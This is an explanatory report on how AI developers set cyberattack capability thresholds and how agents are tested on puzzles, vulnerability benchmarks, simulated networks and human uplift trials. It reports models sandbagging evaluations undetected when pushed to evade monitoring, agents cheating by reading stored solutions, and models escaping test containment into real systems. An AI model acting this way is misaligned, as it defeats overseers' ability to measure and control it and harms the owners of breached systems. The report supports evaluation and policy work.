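Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February, eleven days after the Forum's report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, and for automated research, but none for cyberattack. The log of later changes does not mention cyber, so the February rewrite apparently removed it. Anthropic still assesses the risk. A separate document it published in December 2025 to comply with a Californian law covers cyber offence in tiers of capability. OpenAI also keeps a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier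 Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union, so readers need both of a company's documents to know what it has promised.

OpenAI was still using almost the same wording for its Critical threshold in September 2026. The entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft date from January, and companies revise these texts often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions between February and July.

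### One test, six answers

In a hypothetical test, testers tell a model to take over a company's network and give it no further help. The network is a simulation, fully patched and protected by two-factor authentication, with nobody defending it. The model succeeds, finding and exploiting one previously unknown flaw along the way. In a similar real case, AISI reported in December 2026 that two of OpenAI's Astra models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network.

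Under Meta's first threshold, the answer is yes, almost word for word. But Meta's decision also depends on how much its own model adds to the danger. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta can release a model that gives no significant uplift, must keep one that gives significant uplift in-house, and stops development at the critical level. If a rival's model can already do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own adds little.

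OpenAI's High threshold is crossed too. Whether the Critical threshold is crossed is a matter of interpretation. Meeting either of its two conditions would be enough. The first is not met, because a single simulated network does not amount to many real-world critical systems. The second requires novel strategies against hardened targets, and it is unclear whether one new flaw makes a strategy novel.

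The model probably crosses Amazon's threshold, since a student could give it the same instruction. But Amazon would have to show that the flaw was valuable and that the student could not have found it with other public tools, because there is no "material uplift" if a free open-weight model finds it too.

Microsoft's thresholds depend on what people can do with a model's help, but no people took part in the test. A controlled trial would measure this directly. Without one, Microsoft would have to infer that a novice could easily use a model that needs only a goal. The order of its levels is also odd, because exploiting a major vulnerability is enough for Critical if a low-skilled person can do it, while High requires a disruptive or destructive attack, which the test did not include.

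Google DeepMind cannot use the test to determine whether a model has reached its threshold. To estimate "additional expected harm at severe scale", it would need to know how many attackers would use the model, whom they would target, and what losses they would cause. The Forum lists this as a capability threshold, but in practice it is a risk threshold. Anthropic's January wording depended partly on whether an intrusion was hard to detect, which cannot be tested on a network without defenders. Its current policy has no cyber threshold.

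The same evidence clearly meets one threshold, probably meets several others, and cannot settle another, because some companies define their thresholds by what the model does, others by what a person could do with it, and Google DeepMind by the harm that would follow. Thresholds can be made more measurable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets one cyber tier at the point where a model solves, with 50 per cent reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. METR does not present this as an ideal, and reliability is hard to estimate from a few attempts. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. But two companies applying METR's rule would at least be using the same criterion.

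### What the wording leaves open

If a model raises novices' success rate in a trial from 10 to 20 per cent, it has doubled their chances, but four in five still fail. The policies don't specify whether such an increase is "significant", and the Forum accepts that developers have to use judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study assessed written policies, not what companies did in practice, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

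Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a numerical rule than to prove that uplift was "significant", so the law may discourage companies from being as precise as outsiders need them to be.

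Comparing a new model with other available tools can hide gradual change. If each new model makes attackers 20 per cent more effective than the best existing tool does, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases make them about six times as effective (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). OpenAI avoids this problem when deciding which risks to track by using a fixed comparison with the tools of 2021. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against competitors could lower their standards together.

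The thresholds are also of little use for judging how much a model would help expert attackers backed by a state. Microsoft's Critical level is the clearest exception. A state team needs no help with the steps that stop a novice, so tests built around novices could miss a model that triples the number of zero-days such a team finds in a year. A separate threshold for state teams would need a different threat model and probably help from intelligence agencies, which know what those teams find hard.

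Many smaller harms cause a similar problem. A thousand attacks that cost $200 million each do as much damage as one $200 billion catastrophe, but a team that starts from a single terrible event will think mainly about the catastrophe. OpenAI's High level covers an increase in ordinary attacks, and Meta has its fraud threshold, but neither sets a number of extra attacks that would be too many. The Forum lists cumulative uplift among its open questions.

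### OpenAI's decisions on its own models

OpenAI has made the clearest public decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the success of the company's models on hacking puzzles rose from 27 to 76 per cent between August and November 2025. In December, OpenAI said it would plan as though new models could reach its High rating (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

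OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use.

By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to be rated so high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During that test Astra found and used two zero-days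 that nobody had asked it to look for. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system through flaws it had discovered.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it does not quite meet the threshold as worded, which requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The published examples cover only browsers and one operating system. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, or it may have been unsure and chosen the more cautious rating. Either way, the rating was a judgement on the evidence as a whole rather than a calculation.

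OpenAI slowed some of its work, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the Critical threshold. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on the largest planned run, and monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls. This complied with the framework only if those controls counted as the specified safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. The company also links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Models without a Critical rating had therefore already broken into a real company's systems.

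OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It gave only a limited group access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

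### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July, weeks before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

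At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. The company must get an outside review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Cyber ability alone, however great, does not trigger a review. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law should make developers answer to a government agency on four risks, including offensive cyber operations, for which its own scaling policy no longer sets a threshold.

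An outside judge would still depend on tests whose results the model might distort. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Nothing suggests that it did so unprompted. Still, this ability makes a result below a threshold weaker evidence than a result above one, because a model can hide an ability but can hardly fake a working exploit.

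OpenAI also has no level above Critical. METR's example framework always includes at least one tier beyond the developer's current models, so that the next advance triggers further safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating as its predecessor, and stronger successors presumably will too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's rewrite had already moved from fixed lists of controls towards such arguments. A developer that must argue for safety every time no longer needs a new threshold for each advance. But someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very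 different views on that.

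## Testing what a model can do alone

Anyone judging a developer's argument for safety needs evidence of what the model can do. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which the model works as an agent without human help. The methods range from exam questions, which a computer can mark by the thousand, to simulated company networks, which take months to build and may yield a dozen results. The simpler tests became too easy first, so judgements about the strongest models now depend on a few slow experiments.

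The timing of a test also matters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards prevent. They also test close to release, because late training can change a model's abilities. A score from a model without safeguards doesn't measure what a customer can get from it, and a low score from a model with safeguards may only mean that the model refused.

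### Question sets

A question set tests a model's knowledge. The model might have to choose which of four descriptions fits a flaw in a piece of code, and its score is the share of correct answers. Guessing alone earns 25 per cent on such questions, so a model can score 60 per cent by answering fewer than half from knowledge and guessing the rest. Amazon has cited a question set called CyberMetric, and Microsoft has cited one called SecBench.

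Question sets are easy to run, and anyone can repeat them on a new model. A very low score is informative, because a model that cannot recognise a flaw is unlikely to exploit one. A high score is weaker evidence, since a model may answer questions about attacks correctly without being able to carry one out.

Two more problems affect question sets and most other tests. Contamination occurs when the model's training text included the questions or answers, so the model can recall a solution instead of working it out. Saturation occurs when models get nearly everything right, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. If two models score 98 and 99 per cent on a thousand questions, the gap is ten questions, which a few mistakes in the answer key could explain.

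### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a secret piece of text, the flag, in a small program or machine. The agent has to find and exploit a weakness to read the flag. A computer can check the answer, and a plausible guess is very unlikely to pass.

The best-known collection, Cybench, has 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions, all recent when its creators chose them in 2024. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have cited it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated it, so Cybench scores no longer separate the strongest models.

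The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own puzzles and similar short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The expert level is meant for people with ten or more years of experience, and no model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time a year later. In a later comparison, gentic.news gives 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The 2.8-point gap between the models is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between the two figures for Mythos Preview, so it does not show that either model is better.

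Puzzles are easier than real attacks partly because the agent knows that there is a weakness and what it has to find. People also publish solutions after competitions, so a model's training data likely includes some of them. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while an intruder has to combine many.

Comparing companies' results is harder still. An agent's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard for scaffolds. Testers also count attempts differently. AISI reports the average success of single attempts, while OpenAI has run each puzzle 16 times and counted it as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success at each independent attempt would score 20 per cent by AISI's method and about 93 per cent by OpenAI's, because the chance of twelve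 failures in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. Both figures are legitimate, since an attacker can usually try again, but they are not directly comparable.

### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real programs, which are much larger than puzzles. It uses 1,507 flaws that developers had already patched in 188 software projects. The agent receives the unpatched code, typically about 390,000 lines, and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words. It then has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

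A computer runs this input on the program before and after the patch. In the cinema example, an order for minus two tickets should break the old program but not the repaired one. An input that breaks both has probably triggered a different flaw, so the agent gets no credit for reproducing the one in the description.

When the test appeared in June 2025, the best agent succeeded on 11.9 per cent of the flaws. In a revised version of the study, the best result was 22 per cent, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300. With minimal reasoning, the same model scored only 7.7 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini did badly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so its score reflected its caution as well as its ability. The scaffold also affected which flaws a model succeeded on. Four scaffolds using the same model had similar scores, but together they succeeded on nearly twice as many flaws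 as the best one alone.

The researchers looked for contamination by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference, but GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7 per cent of the older flaws and 5.6 per cent of the newer ones. It solved eight of the 142 newer flaws, and matching its older rate would have taken about 14. With so few cases, the check could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also put their data online, which makes contamination a greater worry for every model trained since.

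Within a year, CyberGym too was close to saturation. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the limit. It also found that about 5 per cent of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. The instructions also don't make clear enough that only the described flaw counts. Frontier models can crash the program at least 95 per cent of the time if any flaw will do, so in some of their recorded failures they did crash it, but through a different flaw.

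Crashing a program falls far short of breaking into a system, so ExploitBench measures how much control an agent gains over Chrome's V8 component, using 41 known flaws. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on this test but only 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Published solutions may have helped Astra on the original, or the new flaws may be harder, and the two scores are not enough to tell which. The lower score is still a better guide to what Astra could do with a newly disclosed flaw.

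Even 39 per cent might be close to the maximum, because some flaws cannot give an attacker full control. Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, a separate collection of 898 flaws. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 per cent of these can be exploited to run an attacker's code under the test's default settings. If OpenAI used those settings, Astra solved roughly two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

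*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, also covers defence. It asks agents to find, demonstrate and repair 920 real flaws. The researchers ran tests written by the programs' own developers to check that patches didn't stop attacks by breaking the programs. Agents were good at patching but had trouble finding and demonstrating flaws. The typical patch changes only seven lines, and an agent that has already triggered the flaw knows where to look.

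### Searching real software

Testers can avoid contamination by asking an agent to find flaws that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without telling them where to look. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. The researchers confirmed seven distinct zero-days from GPT-4.1's crashes and 22 from GPT-5's, including four that both models found. The main test had accidentally turned up nine more, for a total of 34. The first version of the study reported 15 zero-days.

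Finding a zero-day in current software is strong evidence that a model can find such flaws, but the number it finds is a poor measure of its skill. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so testers can't calculate what percentage the model found. The count also depends on how much the testers spend. Research on fuzzers recommends 30 runs of 24 hours for each program, which would be more than 300,000 hours for 431 projects.

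Spending also makes it hard to interpret what Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

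Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. That advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This would still help both attackers and defenders, since people have to check what the model reports.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can let an agent attack without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four connected sub-networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

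Testers limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each run can use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising this limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent. An attacker needs only money to use more tokens, and a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The table combines these results with AISI's tests from spring 2026.

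| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs that took over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
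| GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

The trend is clear, but small differences could be due to chance. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so the two versions of Mythos Preview might be equally good at this range. gentic.news reported an early count of two in ten for GPT-5.5.

Step counts can exaggerate progress because some steps are harder than others. Before Mythos Preview, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. At the time, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for all 32 steps but only about six for those 22, or 43 per cent of the total.

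Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Because both versions share a name, a reader who knows only that name may not know which results apply to the product on sale.

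An outside tester can use the same range for several companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare. Irregular's test CyScenarioBench consists of complete attack scenarios. According to Epoch AI, which checked with Irregular that the scores were comparable, the share of runs completed was 36.7 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed no runs.

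Agents can also cheat, for example by reading a stored solution instead of breaking in. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of a run as well as its score. They also have to contain the agent, which several have failed to do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, apart from the Hugging Face intrusion, models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

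### Zero Energy

In the AI Security Institute's (AISI) older ranges, designers planted weak points for a model to find, so a model could succeed without being able to break into a well-built network. To test whether a model could break into such a network, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that simulates the IT network of a fictional company with valuable commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise."

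The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The network follows many practices that experts recommend to real companies. Nobody could be certain that it had a way in, so a failure by the model would have been hard to interpret, but a success would mean the model had found something the designers had missed.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

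| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if its true success rate were much below 75 per cent, but they don't prove that it never fails.

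The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This makes it less likely that they were repeating solutions from their training data. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and the UK's AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

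Cheaper model use also lowers the success rate an attacker needs to break even. Marcus Hutchins estimated that an April model cost $8,000 to $42,000 per success on an easier network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is about a fiftieth of the lower figure. If model use were the only expense, a gang seeking $75,000 from the water utility would break even if one in every 446 attempts led to payment. But a gang has other expenses and cannot buy the model in the form that AISI tested.

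### What the test conditions mean

AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the model can do, which is what matters for a capability threshold. AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. The result also indicates what someone could do with the model if they stole a copy or found a reliable way past the safeguards. It does not measure how likely an attack through ChatGPT is, because an ordinary customer would have to get past refusals and monitoring at many points in an operation that lasts for hours.

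An error in setting up the range also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this was a head start. The test shows that the models could take over the network with the extra access, but not whether they could have done so without it. A real attacker might have to obtain that access separately, perhaps by stealing a password.

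GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest the error did not make the network easy, assuming Sol had the same advantage. But they don't show how much the error helped the stronger models. AISI could find out by correcting the error and repeating the runs, which would cost only $168 each in model use.

The network also had no human defence team, so nobody would disconnect a machine or reset a password, however much noise the agents made. If a real team had a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an agent would last 5.3 hours about 57 per cent of the time, 15.4 hours about 20 per cent of the time, and 42.6 hours about 1 per cent of the time. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a careful agent might work more quietly. But against a company that watches its network, a success rate of twelve out of twelve could fall to one in five, and GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed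 would matter far more than it did in the test.

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, because they might do better with a larger budget, better tools or an expert's guidance. But their success rate against real companies could be lower, because the test made success easier by leaving out defenders and giving the models extra access.

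Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra in September. It judged that the model could threaten real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet the model took over Zero Energy, also a hardened network, in every completed run. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", AISI may have allowed more time, or the takeovers may have depended on the setup error. Until someone runs the model on both sets of targets, the safest conclusion is that it can defeat a network built to good standards if nobody is monitoring it, and that stronger protection might still stop it.

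### Tests with defenders

There is much less evidence about monitored networks. In Irregular's individual tests of evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100 per cent, up from Sol's 85. Astra therefore improved much more at breaking in than at hiding, which suggests that detection is a good place for defenders to spend money.

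AISI let agents search for mistakes in the setup of its research platform, using a copy with the same defences as the live system. A basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This was one product in one exercise, but companies should not assume that a similar product would detect an agent.

AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response. Scores on these ranges should include how long the agent went unnoticed and how much it achieved before the defenders stopped it, because an agent that steals the research has succeeded even if the defenders later remove it.

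### The British government's advice

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the day AISI published its results. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to reassess cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

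This advice doesn't depend on the details of Zero Energy. Exposing fewer systems gives any attacker fewer places to start. Patching within hours helps against known flaws, which most attackers will keep using as long as those flaws work, but not against flaws nobody has discovered. Companies also need to limit what an intruder can reach and to detect intrusions quickly. Many British businesses have no policy of patching even within two weeks. For them, a target of hours is unrealistic without more staff or automatic updates, but they can take unnecessary systems off the internet now.

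### How fast the ability is growing

AISI's best-known growth estimates, a doubling every eight months and later every 4.7 months, come from its short tasks, not its ranges. Human experts were timed completing more than a third of these tasks, and AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the others take. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

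The faster estimate is fairly robust for models released before Mythos Preview. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, according to the AI Security Institute. METR's separate software engineering tests implied a doubling every 4.2 months over a similar period.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were too capable for the method to measure. AISI has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI cannot tell from these tasks whether the model's limit is 15 hours or 150. At one doubling every 4.7 months, growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years, but Mythos Preview arrived just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time at cyber tasks, but Mythos Preview is ahead of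 the trend even after a generous correction.

AISI also limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Most of these tests measure exploitation, so the index gives little information about how fast models are improving at finding flaws or avoiding detection.

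After Zero Energy, AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow. But AISI cannot calculate a growth rate from the new range, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and the Astra models always did. To measure the rate, AISI needs tasks that current models complete only some of the time, and it has to build new ones faster than the models improve. Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as AISI's February estimate for one doubling.

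### Access before release

Developers give some government institutes access to models before launch. An institute that tested a model after launch, as an ordinary customer, would learn of a danger too late and would have to work around the safeguards. AISI gets early access and, as a trusted partner, can have the developer's filters disabled. It runs its own tests, so it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

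AISI had begun such tests by February 2024. That April, Britain and the United States agreed to test models together and share access, and by the end of the year their institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and the US institute, CAISI, also made agreements with developers that month. Developers cooperate with both institutes voluntarily.

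Even with early access, AISI may not test the version people will use. The version of Mythos Preview it examined before release was weaker than the one it received later. A developer that improves a model after the government's test should submit the new version for testing, or at least show that its cyber abilities have not changed.

Testers can also have little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The public learned the results on 1 December, after customers had been using the model for roughly two weeks. An institute in this position can warn the developer and the government before launch, but outsiders cannot check whether the warning affected the decision to launch.

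Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can test it without the developer's permission. But by then the developer cannot withdraw it, because people have already downloaded copies. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, though their developers are under the least obligation to allow it.

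## Measuring how much AI helps human attackers

A developer cannot tell how much a model would help a person by testing the model alone, because a novice may ask it the wrong questions and an expert may supply the judgement it lacks. Several companies' thresholds depend on this help, which safety researchers call uplift and define as how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can work with a model than with the best other tools.

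A model's uplift depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Suppose 30 per cent of novices can complete an attack with a new model, 15 per cent can do it with a search engine and free security tools, and 28 per cent can do it with an older model that anyone can download. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over ordinary tools but only two over the older model. A government studying how AI has changed crime needs the larger figure, but a company that wants to release the new model will prefer to quote the smaller one.

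### Kinds of uplift

A model may let a novice do something they couldn't do before, such as take over a company's server. It may let an expert finish a week's work in an afternoon. It may also make an attempt cheaper without making it faster or more likely to succeed, as when an agent replaces hired labour. It may let a gang attack forty companies at once instead of one. An attacker may also hand a whole step to the model, such as writing the exploit, so their own skill at that step no longer matters.

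*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each success. Gains in these factors multiply. If AI increases the number of attackers by 50 per cent, triples the attempts each one makes and raises the chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent, the number of successful attacks is 5.4 times as high (1.5 × 3 × 1.2). An experiment that measured only the chance of success would show a gain of two percentage points.

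The researchers who built these models estimated the effects by asking experts, and language models acting as experts, what a given score on tests such as Cybench would imply. This method covers all four quantities, but the answers are informed opinions. An experiment with people gives firmer evidence, though it covers less.

### A controlled trial, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model helps novices break into a badly maintained office server. Researchers recruit 80 people who are comfortable with computers but have no security training. They randomly give 40 of them access to the model and use the other 40 as a control group. If the volunteers chose their own group, the keener or more experienced ones might all choose the model, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of that group's success was due to the model.

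Both groups get the same server, the same eight hours and the same ordinary tools, including a search engine and free security software. Keeping AI away from the control group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. If a quarter of the control group did so and got the full benefit, the study would measure a true gain of 22.5 points as about 17. Researchers can reduce the problem by blocking AI sites, recording screens and finishing within a day. Pay also matters, because volunteers on a flat fee may give up where a criminal would persist.

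The researchers decide in advance what counts as success, such as reading a particular file on the server. Otherwise they could check twenty measures afterwards and report the one that happened to support their view. They should also record partial progress, in case almost nobody finishes.

Suppose 5 of the 40 people in the control group succeed, and 14 of the 40 with the model do. The success rates are 12.5 and 35 per cent, so the gain is 22.5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this gain would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

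√(0.125 × 0.875 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.092,

or 9.2 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 4 to 41 points. The model nearly tripled the success rate in this trial, yet its true benefit might be slight, or it might be large enough for half of all novices to succeed.

If only 10 people had succeeded with the model, the success rate would still have doubled, but the confidence interval would run from about –4 to 29 points. Because that range includes zero, the researchers would have to report no statistically significant uplift. They would need about 150 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling, and nearly 4,000 in each to detect the rise from 10 to 12 per cent. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

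### Three experiments with hackers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that Meta ran for the 2024 release of its Llama 3 models. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them offensive security experts, had an hour to attack a practice system without a model, then another hour to attack a different system with Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack and experts completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack.

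Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the novices may have improved because they had already practised for an hour. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some people may have been rushed in the second hour because they had meetings. Giving half the participants the model first would have separated its effect from that of practice. The result is mainly of historical interest, since the model is more than two years old.

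*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a larger trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had to carry out three attacks from start to finish. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so those attacks revealed little about uplift. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

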